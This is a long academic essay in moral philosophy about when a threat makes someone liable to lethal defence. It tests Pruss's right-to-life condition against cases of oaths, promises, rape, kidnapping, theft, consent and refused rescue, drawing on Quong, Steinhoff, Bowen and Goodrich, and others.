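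Pruss's argument requires the threat to be wrong because it infringes the right to life. The officer's broken promise made her threat wrong, but it was supposed to be irrelevant to whether you may kill her. If a threat only had to be wrong and to infringe the right to life, an equally irrelevant oath could give the workman permission to kill. Pruss's wording also fits the stricter condition, since he contrasts a threat that wrongs someone by violating the right to life with one that is wrong "by violating a promise". But his officer cases cannot establish that condition, because the officer does not infringe your right to life.

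Pruss's demand on a moral theory is therefore slightly stronger than it first appears. The theory must show whether the engineer's act is wrong because it infringes the workman's right to life. Showing that the act is wrong and that it infringes this right is not enough, since both are true of the sworn engineer's act.

### Can an oath outweigh five lives?

One could reply that the case is impossible. Nobody should let five people die to keep an oath about a switch, so the oath does not bind the engineer. She does nothing wrong by turning the trolley, and the workman gains nothing from the oath. This reply is probably right about the case as described. Likewise, the officer's promise would not have bound her if using her friend's gun had been the only way to save her life.

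The officer's promise did bind her because she had another gun, so suppose the engineer has another lever. Either lever will send the trolley onto the workman's track, but she has sworn never to touch the older one. She reaches for it anyway, because she has always wanted to know how it feels to pull it. Since she could save the five and still keep her oath, the oath now only has to outweigh her curiosity, not their lives. Her act is wrong, and it will kill a man who has kept his right to life, but he plainly does not gain a right to kill her because she chose the wrong lever.

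The oath could also be decisive if there were fewer people on the main track. Suppose that saving three people only just justifies killing one, and that the oath makes turning the trolley wrong. Neither the oath nor the workman's right would make the act wrong alone, so his right is part of the reason it is wrong. But a colleague who had sworn no oath could still permissibly turn the trolley, and the workman seems to have the same claim against each of them. It is better to say that the infringement of his right must be enough to make the act wrong without the oath.

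That formulation also covers acts that are wrong for two reasons. Suppose nobody is on the main track, and an engineer who has sworn the oath turns the trolley towards the one person out of malice. Her act would be wrong even if it infringed nobody's right to life, because she has broken her oath. So we cannot require that the act would have been permissible without the infringement. We should instead ask whether it would still be wrong if she had never sworn the oath, and it would be, because it is murder.

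A promise to the workman himself is harder to classify. Suppose the engineer promised him, when he agreed to work on the side track, that she would never turn a trolley onto it while he was there. Without the promise, she could permissibly turn the trolley to save the five. If the promise makes turning it wrong, the workman's case for killing her seems stronger than it was against the engineer with two levers, because she owes the promise to him and it protects his life. The encyclopedia mentions John Gardner's similar idea that a harm wrongs its victim more when it comes from a parent, a police officer or anyone else whose job is to protect that victim.

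Pruss contrasts violating the right to life with violating a promise, but the engineer promised the workman not to kill him. If that promise strengthens his right that she not kill him, then breaking it and violating his right to life may be the same wrong. We could then say that the workman may kill the engineer but not a colleague who promised him nothing. This is uncomfortable, since five people will die if he kills her. But unlike an oath about a lever, the promise at least bears on whether she may take his life.

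## Lethal defence against rape, enslavement and theft

The engineer at the switch and the officer with two guns both threaten somebody's life, but a rapist may not want to kill anyone, and a slaver needs his victim alive. Most people still think that a woman may kill a rapist if nothing less will stop him, and that people may kill to avoid enslavement, torture or maiming. Pruss's formula mentions only the right to life, so on a literal reading none of these victims may kill.

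Pruss probably did not intend this. His August post is only about lethal threats, and in July he set aside "less serious threats, where health but not life is threatened". But rape and enslavement are not minor threats to health, and a general account of lethal self-defence has to cover them.

### The right to life on its own

One could defend the literal reading by pointing out that rapists and kidnappers often threaten to kill victims who resist. To avoid this complication, Steinhoff (2016), in *Proportionality in Self-Defense*, describes a villain who will lock up an innocent woman for three years, in conditions like those of a Western prison, and then let her go. She knows that he will not otherwise harm her. Steinhoff thinks she may kill him if necessary, and says that Western legal systems would agree. If Steinhoff is right, she may certainly kill a man who means to enslave her for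 life.

The literal reading also gives the kidnapper too much protection. Steinhoff makes this objection to the legal scholar Fiona Leverick, and it applies equally to the literal version of Pruss's condition, if meeting that condition is enough to justify killing:

1. The kidnapper threatens nobody's life, so he keeps his right to life.
2. If his victim or a police officer tries to kill him to prevent the kidnapping, she threatens to violate that right.
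3. Such a threat justifies lethal self-defence.
4. So the kidnapper may kill her, and anyone else who tries to stop him by lethal means.

McMahan's view that an attacker may not shift harm onto a less responsible victim might block the last step. But the woman would still wrong her kidnapper by using the only defence that works.

### Comparing harms

Proportionality, the requirement that defensive harm not be excessive, has two parts. Suppose a man can stop his attacker only with a grenade that will also injure a bystander. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan calls the limit on harm to the attacker *narrow* proportionality and the limit on harm to the bystander *wide* proportionality. Narrow proportionality determines which threats a victim may stop by killing the attacker.

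The simplest standard is that a defender may do no more harm than the attacker threatens to do. Quong (2013) rejects this standard in *Proportionality in Defensive Harm* because it forbids killing to prevent a violent rape or an injury that would leave the victim quadriplegic.

Leverick uses a similar comparison to rule out killing in defence of property. She holds that an aggressor forfeits his right to life by becoming an unjust immediate threat to another person's life, and that he cannot forfeit it by threatening property, because no property is worth more than a human life. Steinhoff replies that threatening a life may be only one way to forfeit the right. Leverick needs the further premise that people forfeit a right only by threatening something at least as valuable as what that right protects.

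In Steinhoff's counterexample, Luisa hates Anna and swings a signed baseball bat worth 3,000 euros at Anna's 1,000-euro laptop. Anna can save the laptop only by cutting the bat in half with a machete. On Leverick's premise, Anna would have to let Luisa smash the laptop, and bullies could protect themselves by choosing expensive weapons. This refutes the premise as a general rule. Leverick could still say that lives are different from bats, but she would then need an argument about lives.

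Steinhoff also imagines a man who has kidnapped 7,000 people over twenty years, holding each for three years. The only way to stop him is to kill him. If each victim must submit because three years of freedom are worth less than a life, he can go on kidnapping people indefinitely. Steinhoff says Leverick cannot justify killing him by appealing to his future victims, because killing him today is not necessary to save them when somebody could do it tomorrow. This argument is too hasty, since always waiting until tomorrow would save nobody. But the case makes it hard to believe that one kidnapper's life always outweighs his victims' freedom.

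Rodin objects to adding up small losses in this way, because it might justify killing a man to stop him depriving hundreds of millions of viewers of an episode of *Baywatch*. Steinhoff answers that some losses, unlike three years in a cell, may be too small to count towards the total, however many people suffer them.

### Counting the wrong as well as the harm

*Proportionality and Self-Defense* (Uniacke 2011) replaces equal harm with *comparable seriousness* as the test of proportionality, which counts the wrong the victim is fending off as well as the harm. An attacker who is liable to defensive force suffers harm but is not wronged, whereas his victim would suffer both harm and wrong. A victim may therefore do more harm than she faces, which explains why a woman may kill a rapist even if death is a greater harm than rape.

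Leverick also allows killing to prevent rape, but she has difficulty explaining why. She says that rape comes close to being "a wrong equivalent to a deprivation of life itself". As Steinhoff reports, Uniacke objects that Leverick compares harms to argue against killing thieves but switches to comparing wrongs to justify killing rapists. Steinhoff adds that rape is not equivalent to murder, since the law punishes murder more severely and most people would rather survive a rape than die.

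Uniacke's objection is the stronger one. People's preference for surviving shows that death is the greater harm, but not how the wrongs compare. A wrong can also be serious enough to justify killing without being as serious as murder. Leverick could say this about rape, but she would then have to give up the argument that, because property is worth less than life, defending it never justifies killing.

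Uniacke's standard is also incomplete, because it identifies what to weigh but not how much weight to give each consideration. She says it is clearly disproportionate to kill someone to prevent a minor assault, but Steinhoff points out that a person could accept her standard and still disagree.

### How strong is the right?

Quong argues that proportionality depends on the *stringency* of the threatened right, meaning how hard it is to justify infringing it. He thinks three things determine stringency: how the right reflects its holder's moral status, how badly the holder would suffer if someone infringed it, and how the other person would cause the harm. Killing a man who is about to break your finger is disproportionate because your right against a broken finger is not stringent enough.

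Steinhoff (2016), in *Quong on Proportionality in Self-defense and the “Stringency Principle”*, quotes a later version of the principle that uses numbers. Suppose a broken arm would cause Betty 30 units of harm, and Albert could justifiably break it only to spare somebody else more than 120 units. Then Betty may impose up to 120 units of harm on Albert to stop him from wrongfully breaking her arm.

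This test works well in the case of rape. Hardly anyone thinks a person may commit rape to save somebody else's life, so by this test the right against rape is stringent enough to justify killing. The kidnapping case is harder. If it were permissible to confine an innocent person for three years when nothing else would save another person's life, the test would seem to forbid the woman to kill her kidnapper. Quong could reply that confining her for the kidnapper's own purposes is worse than confining her to save a life, but the test would then depend heavily on how much worse it is.

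Steinhoff objects that Quong gives no reason for measuring Betty's right by what Albert may do to help *somebody else*. Her right is against Albert, so perhaps we should ask what he may do to her to spare himself. But people who think Betty may kill Albert to save her arm will also deny that he may break it to save himself from her defence. They would end up with the view they started with, so Steinhoff concludes that Quong's principle is circular or pointless.

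The charge of circularity is fair against the measure Steinhoff prefers, but not against Quong's own. We can judge whether Albert may break a stranger's finger to save a child from drowning without a view about self-defence. But Quong still needs a reason to think that the two limits match.

### Killing a thief

German courts in the Weimar period allowed an owner to shoot someone stealing an apple if there was no other way to stop the thief. Steinhoff does not recommend this, but he denies that it necessarily violates the thief's right to life. He discusses Robert Schopp's case of a frail old farmer selling apples at a market. A bully takes one and asks what she is going to do about it, and she shoots him. Steinhoff argues that the bully cannot complain if he would have shot her for stealing an apple from him.

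This argument fails because the bully can lose his standing to criticise the farmer without losing his right to life. A hypocrite can be wronged even if he is in no position to complain about it. If the bully would happily have burned down the farmer's house over an apple, that would not entitle her to burn down his.

Steinhoff's other argument applies to thieves who would never shoot anyone. He thinks the limits of the right to life depend partly on a society's rules, as a just rate of sales tax does. In a reasonably fair society that permits killing thieves, he says, a thief has no complaint unless he belongs to a group the property system has unjustly excluded. Steinhoff compares this with lawful arrest. An innocent suspect may not resist the police, because his right to freedom does not protect him from arrest on good evidence.

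Social rules may well settle close cases. Societies can set different tax rates because many rates are fair, but we would need a further argument to show that a rule permitting people to kill over an apple is also fair. A thief who knows the rule has accepted a risk, but accepting a risk does not by itself forfeit the right to life. For example, a hiker keeps that right even if she knowingly crosses land whose owner has threatened to shoot trespassers.

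Steinhoff also separates the attacker's rights from a *precautionary rule*, which protects innocent people and other social interests by limiting defensive force. This rule can make it wrong to shoot a thief even if he has no right not to be shot. On that view, the farmer may act wrongly without violating the thief's right to life, and Pruss's condition would not let the thief shoot back.

### Any right at all?

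Steinhoff defines self-defence as defence against violations of claim-rights. Rickless (2018), in *The Nature of Self-Defense*, thinks this is too broad. In his view, someone who stops Jane from taking his property is defending the property, not himself. Rickless holds that self-defence protects only claims to interests closely tied to the person, namely existence, integrity and freedom.

In his *Replies*, Steinhoff says that people naturally speak of defending themselves against theft. He argues that my "self" is just me, and that theft harms me, as a broken finger does. Rickless might object that my laptop is not me, but Steinhoff can answer that my freedom is not me either.

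Steinhoff is probably right about ordinary speech, but the dispute is about what to call an act. Rickless could allow Anna to destroy the baseball bat and call it defence of property, and Steinhoff could call it self-defence and still forbid her to kill. Rickless's list is more useful as a guide to which rights might justify killing. Life, bodily integrity and freedom cover murder, maiming, torture, rape and enslavement, but not property such as the apple. Even these rights justify killing only to stop serious violations, since a slap also violates bodily integrity.

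A wider version of Pruss's condition would be:

*A threat justifies lethal defence only if it wrongs the person threatened by violating a right of theirs that is grave enough to make killing proportionate.*

The right to life is then the clearest example of such a right, but not the only one. As with the engineer who swore an oath, the threat must be wrong *because* it infringes the right in question. The wider condition still rules out the officer's broken promise, since a claim about which gun she uses is not nearly grave enough. It also requires more of a moral theory than Pruss did, because the theory must determine how grave the violation is as well as whom it wrongs and in what respect. Without some account of gravity, the condition requires only that killing be proportionate.

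### Equal harms and different wrongs

The gravity of a violation may depend on more than the injury. Quong describes two cases in which Albert is about to break Betty's leg by sending rocks down a hill. In Stroll, he is lost in thought and has missed a sign warning of rockslides. In Revenge, he pushes the rocks at her because she refused to go on a date with him. Quong thinks a passer-by is permitted to do more harm to Albert in Revenge, although Betty's injury would be the same.

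In Revenge, Albert is more to blame and also acts in a worse way, so the pair does not show which difference matters. The encyclopedia gives a better-matched pair, based on Quong's later work. Anthony negligently dislodges rocks that will hit Violet. Anish negligently concludes that Vania has pushed a boulder at an innocent person, and shoves her in front of it to stop it. Both men are negligent and both victims face the same injury, but Anish would *use* Vania's body. If using someone is a graver wrong than injuring her as a side effect, Vania may be permitted to use more force than Violet.

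Violet could reasonably ask why she should have to endure more harm because Anthony is merely careless. Anyone who finds her complaint convincing should doubt that the way a person causes harm affects proportionality. Such an effect seems more plausible near the point at which killing becomes proportionate. If one man is about to crush a stranger's foot through careless driving and another is about to saw off a prisoner's foot for fun, it seems easier to justify killing the torturer. Both men violate their victim's right to bodily integrity, but the torturer does so in a much worse way.

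### A murderer who promised not to hurt his victim

An attacker may also wrong one person in two ways at once. Gardner (2012), in *Criminals in Uniform*, explains that a killing is morally worse when the killer had a special duty to protect the victim, because killing people is as far as one can get from protecting them. Police officers, parents and spouses have such duties. He does not conclude that these killers are always more to blame, since they may have the stronger justification or excuse that a graver breach needs.

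The encyclopedia suggests that the extra wrong may allow more defensive force. A simple test, not taken from Gardner or Quong, is a case in which Mark is about to murder Paul, whom he once promised never to hurt. Paul may kill Mark, but he would be allowed to even if Mark had promised him nothing. The promise also does not let Paul kill a bystander he would otherwise have to spare, because the bystander has broken no promise.

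The promise could make a difference only if the threat were smaller. Suppose Mark is about to break Paul's finger with a hammer, and Paul can stop him only by breaking both of Mark's arms. Suppose also that it would be proportionate for Paul to break one of a stranger's arms to save his finger, but not both. May Paul break both of Mark's arms?

Quong's test suggests that he may. It is harder to justify breaking someone's finger after promising not to hurt him, so the promise seems to make Paul's right more stringent. This is awkward for Quong, who thinks that only moral status, harm and how the harm is caused affect stringency, though he says his account could still hold if other factors were added.

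But the test seems too broad. If the hammer is Paul's and Mark promised not to use it, that also makes the blow slightly harder to justify, yet nobody would let Paul break a second arm for the sake of the hammer. Mark's promise never to hurt Paul at least concerns Paul's body, but suppose Mark has forgotten it because of a head injury. He still breaks his word, but he is no more to blame than a stranger who made the same attack, and it is hard to believe that Paul may do more to him than to the stranger. The promise probably seemed important because Mark's treachery makes him more blameworthy.

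Rodin and McMahan think an attacker's blame can itself permit more force against him, but Quong disagrees. He compares two muggers who make the same threat, one of them partly excused because other people have mildly coerced him, and thinks their victims may use the same amount of force. He also imagines a victim who can avoid a broken arm only by inflicting 90 units of harm, the most she may inflict on a fully responsible attacker. If a partial excuse lowered the limit to 80, she would have to let the attacker break her arm, although she is innocent and he is not. If Quong is right, Mark's treachery doesn't permit Paul to use more force. If Rodin and McMahan are right, it may permit a little more, but surely not enough to let him kill Mark to save a finger.

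Promises can affect defensive force in other ways. In a counterexample to Quong, Steinhoff imagines that Albert has often saved Betty's life but may one day suffer a fit of rage and try to break her arm. Betty promises that, if this happens, she will do him no more than 30 units of harm. If she does 120, she wrongs him, although Quong's test allows it. Betty's promise is about defensive force itself and gives Albert a new claim, whereas Mark's promise only repeats a duty he already had. The engineer's promise to the workman also differs from Mark's, because without it she would have been permitted to turn the trolley.

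The possible additions to Mark's attack then compare as follows:

| Besides breaking Paul's finger, the attacker ... | Whom does this wrong? | Does it concern Paul's safety? | May Paul use more force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| breaks an oath never to use a hammer | Perhaps nobody in particular | No | No |
| breaks a promise not to use Paul's hammer | Paul | No | No |
| breaks a promise never to hurt Paul | Paul | Yes | Probably not |
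| is a parent with a duty to protect Paul | Paul | Yes | Disputed |

The oath, like the one the police officer swore about her friend's gun, can make an act much worse without giving anyone a reason to use more force. An oath to protect the public does concern people's safety, but Gardner thinks such oaths mostly reinforce duties that police officers already have because of their role.

The parent is the hardest case. A father has a duty to protect his son, in addition to the duty not to hurt him that strangers also have. But if a father is about to break his son's finger and a stranger is about to break another boy's, the boys need the same protection, and it is not obvious that a passer-by may injure the father more severely than the stranger. The son may have a stronger claim to the passer-by's help, because the person who should be protecting him is attacking him. That is a reason to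 help him first, but not a reason to injure his father more severely.

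## Wrong acts that wrong no one: a consenting victim and a depleted future

Bowen and Goodrich argue that a person can be liable to defensive force without wronging anyone, provided their act is impermissible. They do not discuss Pruss, and most of their cases involve much less than lethal force. But Pruss holds that a threat justifies killing only if it wrongs the person threatened, so if Bowen and Goodrich are right, he needs a reason to treat lethal defence differently.

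### Why it seems to take a right to defeat a right

Thomson and Quong cannot give up the Wrong Restriction, because they explain liability in terms of the rights that a threatener violates or disregards. Frowe could give it up only by substantially revising her view. McMahan's position is less clear. His definition of an unjust threat requires a victim, but Bowen and Goodrich point out that in 2021 he called it intuitive that people can be liable for wrongful acts that determine who will exist.

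The restriction is attractive because rights against harm protect our most important interests. A person should lose such a right without agreeing to it only for a serious reason, and protecting someone else's rights seems serious enough. This is why one might think that only another person's rights can defeat a right against harm.

Susanne Burri also argues that liability concerns a conflict between particular people, and that wider facts about society have no bearing on it. A rich woman, for example, is not liable to harm merely because she benefits from an inequality she did not cause and cannot remedy. Burri says this is easy to explain if liability is a matter of enforcing rights. Bowen and Goodrich reply that one can exclude background inequalities without mentioning rights, by counting only what the person is impermissibly doing here and now.

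### Alma depletes the resources

Some acts affect who will exist. A fertility doctor who can help only one of two couples determines which child is born. A large economic policy can do the same over time, because it changes who meets whom and when they have children.

In Two Policies, which Bowen and Goodrich adapt from Derek Parfit, Alma must choose whether to deplete some resources or conserve them. If she depletes them, people will live slightly better over the next century. Several centuries later, people will live much worse than people would have lived if she had conserved, though their lives will still be worth living. They will also be different people from those who would otherwise have existed. We are to suppose that Alma ought to conserve, and that she chooses to deplete. Three claims about her are inconsistent:

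1. A person is liable to defensive harm for an act only if the act would wrong someone.
2. Alma is liable to some harm for depleting the resources.
3. Alma wrongs nobody by depleting them.

Bowen and Goodrich reject the first claim, so they have to defend the other two.

Bowen and Goodrich argue against the view that Alma is not liable and that harming her is only the lesser evil. On that view, she would keep her right, but the benefit to future generations would outweigh it. They find it hard to believe that we would wrong her at all, since she is culpably doing something seriously wrong, and they add that we would surely not owe her compensation. Their main test supposes that harming a bystander, Bea, would startle Alma into stopping. If harming Alma were merely the lesser evil, we would have no reason to harm her rather than Bea, and we would have to harm Bea if that did slightly less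 harm. But surely we should harm Alma.

Bowen and Goodrich imagine a bomb that will prevent the depletion wherever it lands. We can throw it so that it injures either Alma or Bea as a side effect. It seems that we should let it injure Alma. This suggests that our reason to spare Bea is not only that harming her would use her as a tool, whereas harming Alma would remove the threat Alma poses.

These tests are not equally strong. Thomson's trolley driver may infringe a person's right without owing compensation, so the fact that we would owe Alma none proves little. The comparison with Bea shows that Alma's conduct makes her the better person to harm, but not that she has lost her right. A driver who had to hit either McMahan's man asleep on the shoulder or someone walking well away from the road should perhaps hit the sleeper, but she would still wrong him. The better evidence is that Alma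 seems to have no complaint if we stop her.

The claim that Alma wrongs nobody rests on the usual understanding of harm. The people who live badly several centuries from now are not worse off than they would have been, because they would not otherwise have existed. It is also hard to see how people who never exist could be worse off. Some philosophers say that putting someone in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain, can harm her even if her life is good overall. But the later lives may just contain less that is good. Alma also does not seem to disrespect people by causing them to have lives worth living. A few theories do imply that she wrongs them. David Boonin denies that such choices are wrong at all, which Bowen and Goodrich find incredible.

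Intuition can mislead us about this case. Anyone who pictures the poorer people of the future as Alma's victims will readily agree that she is liable, but may not have accepted that she wrongs nobody. The case tests the Wrong Restriction fairly only if we ask whether she is liable while accepting that she wrongs nobody.

Even if the example succeeds, it does not refute Pruss, because Bowen and Goodrich claim only that Alma is liable to some harm. A harsher variant, which is not theirs, poses a stronger challenge to him. Suppose that depletion will result in billions of people with lives barely worth living, instead of billions of different people who would have flourished, and that only killing Alma will prevent this. Many people would think it permissible to kill Alma, and better to kill her than Bea. If that is because Alma is liable to be killed, a person can lose her right to life without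 threatening anyone else's.

Pruss can reply that killing Alma would be neither self-defence nor the defence of a victim, since there is no victim. His condition is about threats to people, and it could be right about those even if a different principle covers losses that no one suffers. But it would then be an incomplete account of how people lose the right to life.

### A man agrees to die to spare a stranger a migraine

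Consent to Harm bears more directly on Pruss's condition, because in this case someone will die. Consenter used to suffer from migraines and sympathises with people who have them. He agrees that Killer may spare Bystander ten hours of migraine in a way that will kill Consenter as a side effect. Consenter would otherwise go on living a good life. Enforcer can stop Killer.

Bowen and Goodrich think that Killer acts wrongly without wronging Consenter. By consenting, Consenter waives his right not to be killed, which removes one reason against killing him but does not supply a reason to do it. The migraine is only a weak reason, and the value of Consenter's life, which his consent does not reduce, outweighs it.

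A person can apparently give valid consent even to such a bad bargain. Bowen and Goodrich compare a case in which a trolley is about to paralyse one person, and someone on the side track agrees to let a driver turn it towards her, which will kill her. Her death is worse than the other person's paralysis, yet the driver does not seem to wrong her. If her consent is valid, it is hard to see why Consenter's is not, provided he is equally well informed and free from pressure.

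Their other argument concerns how much harm Enforcer may do. They think he may use some force but may not kill Killer, even if nothing else will save Consenter. If the consent were invalid, Killer would be about to violate Consenter's right to life, and people who do that are normally liable to be killed.

This verdict is good evidence for Pruss. Killer's threat is lethal, voluntary and wrong, but it does not violate the right to life of the person threatened, and a third party may not kill to stop it. The example also avoids two difficulties in Pruss's own cases. You attacked the officer, which might explain the verdicts in those cases, but Consenter has attacked nobody. The officer cases also could not rule out the condition that a threat must be wrong because it is lethal. The nun's vow tested that condition, but only for people who think the vow could bind her. Killer's act is wrong because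 it destroys a life worth living, and Enforcer still may not kill him.

Bowen and Goodrich explain the verdict differently. They say that killing someone who has waived his right to life is less seriously wrong than killing someone who has kept it, so Killer is liable to less harm. The two explanations can give different verdicts when the wrong is greater. Suppose that a thousand people validly consent to die for the sake of Bystander's migraine. If only the seriousness of the wrong matters, Killer may now be liable to be killed. On Pruss's condition he is not, though killing him might be the lesser evil. Our intuitions about this case are not much help, because it is hard to imagine a thousand people consenting to this and even harder to trust that they all understood what they were consenting to.

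There are other possible reasons why Enforcer may not kill. One is that Killer is hardly culpable if he made sure that Consenter was of sound mind and gave him time to reconsider. Bowen and Goodrich answer that if liability required culpability, nobody who acted under duress or through a reasonable mistake could be liable. Ferzan accepts something close to that, so their answer will not persuade her.

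One could also say that Consenter has a further right that he cannot waive, perhaps that others respect the value of his life, and that Killer therefore wrongs him. But the woman on the side track would have this right too, and the driver does not seem to violate it.

Finally, killing Killer, who wants to live, might seem a disproportionate way to save Consenter, who is willing to die. Bowen and Goodrich reply, correctly, that death is bad for Consenter whether or not he minds it. But his willingness may matter in another way, because he would presumably refuse Enforcer's help, and many philosophers think a rescuer may not kill even an ordinary murderer if the victim refuses help. To set this aside, suppose Consenter tells Enforcer that he neither wants help nor refuses it. Enforcer still should not kill Killer for doing what Consenter has freely allowed him to do.

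The claim that Killer is liable to *some* harm, the part of the verdict that conflicts with the Wrong Restriction, is less secure. Parry (2017) argues in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* that if someone consents to being harmed, as boxers do, a third party may not protect him by harming the person harming him, because there is no wrong to prevent. Boxing does not settle whether Killer is liable, since boxers usually act permissibly and Killer does not. Still, someone who shares Parry's general view will think that Enforcer may argue with Killer but not hit him.

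### A cat, a canyon and a zookeeper

Bowen and Goodrich think most people can find their own counterexample to the Wrong Restriction just by thinking of a seriously wrong act that wrongs nobody and asking whether it would be permissible to use a little force to stop it.

Robert Nozick considered the view that rights govern how we treat people while utilitarianism governs how we treat animals. On that view, a man named Sid who tortures his cat for fun acts very wrongly but does not wrong the cat, which has no rights. Yet it seems nobody would wrong Sid by stamping on his foot to stop him. Bowen and Goodrich doubt this view of animals, and they disagree with each other about whether every animal that can suffer wrongfully has rights. They include the case for readers who accept the view. The case also shows that their argument need not depend on impersonal value, value that is not value for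 anyone, because Sid's act is bad for the cat.

Other examples are a woman who destroys the Grand Canyon, one who causes human extinction, and one who creates a population on a distant planet whose members can exist only under gross inequality. Destroying the canyon would normally wrong everyone who lives near it or hopes to see it, so for the act to wrong no one, we have to imagine that the woman is one of the last people alive and that nobody else cares about the canyon. It is then less obvious that anyone is permitted to hurt her.

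Their discussion of animals also includes a case of lethal defence. Nour is seventeen and has a summer job at a zoo that plans to kill half its healthy pigs and feed them to the rest. She is to kill them tonight. Animal activists have broken in and can save the pigs only by surprising Nour and slitting her throat. Almost everyone thinks they may not kill her. Some philosophers infer that pigs cannot have a right to life like ours, because if they did, Nour would be about to violate it and would be liable to be killed.

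Bowen and Goodrich respond that the difficulty arises even without animal rights. If serious wrongs can make people liable without violating rights, Nour may be liable on any view that takes the suffering and death of pigs seriously. So if the example counts against one such view, it counts against them all, and rejecting them all would mean giving animals no serious moral weight, which Bowen and Goodrich think is absurd.

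Pruss's condition weakens this response. If only violations of the right to life justify killing, then a person can think it gravely wrong to kill the pigs and still deny that Nour is liable to be killed, though she might be liable to lesser force, such as a shove. The example would then be a problem only for those who think pigs have a right to life as strong as a human being's.

### Liability only for impermissible acts

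Bowen and Goodrich propose replacing the Wrong Restriction with the Impermissibility Restriction. They judge permissibility by the facts rather than the person's evidence, so a reasonable mistake does not make an act permissible in this sense. The two restrictions usually give the same result, because violating someone's rights is usually impermissible.

On this account, a person's liability depends on the weight of the reasons they disregard. Other people's rights provide weighty reasons, which is why the Wrong Restriction seemed plausible, but so do other things. A weighty reason does not usually remove a right, however. The five people on the main track give the engineer a weighty reason to turn the trolley, but the workman on the side track keeps his right not to be killed. Alma's *responsibility* for disregarding weighty reasons is supposed to disable her right, and the workman has disregarded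 none.

If impermissibility were sufficient for liability, and not only necessary, every trivial misdeed would make people liable to whatever it took to stop them. Bowen and Goodrich note that the Wrong Restriction has the same problem, since stealing a pen wrongs its owner. They solve it by making proportionality part of liability. If Jack is about to kick Jill's shin, he may be liable to be kicked in both shins, but not to be killed, even if only killing him would stop the kick. Perhaps anyone responsible for an impermissible act is liable to something, even if only to feeling guilty.

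The restriction affects the dispute about needless defence. Externalists hold that an attacker may not fight back against a woman who shoots when she could safely have left, because she does not wrong him. But if people can be liable without wronging anyone, externalists need another reason why she is not liable. Bowen and Goodrich point out that internalists may be able to use the same reason.

Pruss's condition could give externalists a reason. If the attacker has lost his right to life, she does not threaten to violate it, so he may not kill her. Acting impermissibly might still make her liable to a lesser harm, such as the injury to her hand that McMahan would allow. Internalists cannot use this reason, because on their view she does threaten to violate his right to life.

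The restriction also offers a simple explanation of why justified threateners are not liable. Under it, an engineer who turns a trolley towards one person to save five is not liable because her act is permissible. Philosophers who accept the Wrong Restriction need a longer explanation, since she does wrong the person on the side track. But the simple explanation fails if the engineer has sworn not to touch the lever, since her act is then impermissible.

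### The officer's promise and the officer's oath

The Impermissibility Restriction does not exempt the officer with her friend's gun either, so Bowen and Goodrich need something more to explain why you, her attacker, may not kill her. Proportionality is the obvious candidate, since they say harm must be proportionate to a person's "moral transgression".

This works well for the promise case. Breaking a promise about a gun is a minor wrong, so the officer is liable only to minor harm. Her friend might be allowed to snatch his gun back and bruise her wrist, if she can draw her own gun at once.

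Pruss introduced her oath to raise a problem. It makes her act gravely wrong, and if the permitted harm increases with the gravity of the wrong, a solemn enough oath would make her liable to be killed. Denying that any oath is that solemn doesn't solve the problem, because the officer whose drawing of the gun signals a madman to kill a hundred people does something far worse than break an oath, and you may not kill her either.

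A better measure compares the harm done with the harm it prevents. Killing the officer would save none of the hundred, but it would prevent your death, which is a very great harm. If your death counted in the usual way, killing her would be proportionate. So your death must count for little or nothing, and the natural explanation is that you have lost your right not to be killed.

Someone who wants to avoid relying on your rights could count only the considerations that make the officer's act impermissible. Your death would not count, because she would have been permitted to shoot you with her own gun. That would leave only her oath about the gun, and killing her to stop her breaking it would be disproportionate.

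That gives the right verdict on the officer but the wrong one on Killer. Killer's act is impermissible because of the value of Consenter's life. If preventing the loss of that life counts in full, killing Killer should be proportionate, as it is proportionate to kill a murderer to save one victim. Bowen and Goodrich say he is not liable to death, because Consenter has waived his right. So proportionality must take account of rights, at least when the harm is death. That brings their view of lethal defence close to Pruss's.

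| Act | Whom does it wrong? | Liable to some harm? | Liable to be killed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A murderer attacks his victim | The victim | Yes | Yes |
| Killer kills Consenter, who agreed to it | Nobody | Yes, according to Bowen and Goodrich | No |
| Alma depletes the resources | Nobody | Yes, according to Bowen and Goodrich | Unclear, if enough is at stake |
| The officer breaks her promise | Her friend | Perhaps, to a little | No |
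| The officer breaks her oath | Perhaps nobody in particular | Doubtful | No |

The two restrictions differ on the last row. Suppose the officer swore her oath to God alone, and a passer-by who knows about it could make her use her own gun by twisting her arm. The Wrong Restriction forbids this if breaking the oath wrongs no human being. The Impermissibility Restriction leaves it open. Twisting her arm seems officious, and she could reasonably tell the passer-by that her oath is none of his business. This suggests that some impermissible acts, however grave, make nobody liable to anything. It does not refute Bowen and Goodrich, because they offer no sufficient condition.

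### When the victim refuses help

Consenter gives up his right against Killer, but a victim can also keep her right and refuse to let anyone defend it. In an example from Parry, a man who hates Victim starts sawing through the cable of a lift while she is riding in it. A passer-by could shoot him, but Victim is deeply committed to non-violence and asks the passer-by not to. Many philosophers think the passer-by may not shoot. Yet the man is about to violate Victim's right to life, so Pruss's condition is met. If these philosophers are right, meeting that condition is not enough to justify killing by a third party.

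*Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent* (Bowen, 2021) distinguishes weak and strong versions of this requirement. In one of its cases, an attacker will almost certainly paralyse a woman from the waist down unless stopped. A rescuer could save her by shooting the attacker, but there is a five per cent chance that the shot would leave her without the use of an arm, and she refuses the rescue. The weak version requires her consent because the rescue would endanger her. The strong version requires consent even when the rescue is perfectly safe, as in the lift. Neither version forbids rescuing an unconscious victim, who can neither consent nor refuse.

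Fabre and Parry explain the requirement differently. In *Permissible rescue killings* (2009), Fabre argues that a victim must transfer her right to use force because only she has a special stake in thwarting the attacker. Parry appeals to the victim's control over her own good. He argues that an attacker's liability removes an objection to killing him, but that a rescuer also needs a positive reason to kill, which is normally the victim's survival. A victim who refuses help prevents the rescuer from relying on that reason.

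Parry supports this with two medical cases. In the first, Bob will die without a medicine that comes as a gas, but he refuses it because his religion forbids it. It would be wrong for a doctor to pump the gas into his room. In the second, Bob merely has a bad back, and the man in the next bed needs the gas to avoid a lifelong debilitating illness. Releasing the gas may be permissible, although Bob will breathe it against his will. Saving Bob's life cannot justify releasing the gas in the first case because he has excluded his own good from consideration. He cannot exclude his neighbour's good, so preventing the neighbour's illness may justify it in the second.

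Lazar objects that a person's life is valuable from everyone's point of view, and that the person cannot cancel this value by refusing help. Parry answers that the person does not need to cancel it. A painting may be valuable from everyone's point of view, but its owner still decides what happens to it. Lazar's argument would also seem to imply that doctors may give blood transfusions to patients who refuse them on religious grounds.

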